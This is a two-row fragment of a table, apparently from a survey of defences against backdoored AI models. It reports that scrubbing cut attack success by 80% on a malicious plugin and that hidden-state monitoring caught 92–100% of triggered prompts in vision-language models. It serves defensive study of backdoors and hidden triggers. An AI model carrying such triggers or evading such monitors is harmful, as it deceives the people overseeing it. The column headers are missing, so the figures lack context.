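| Scrubbing | Yes, on a malicious plugin | No | Reported 80% reduction in attack success, without a published procedure |
| Monitoring hidden states | Only on hidden triggers in vision-language models | No | Detected 92–100% of triggered prompts |
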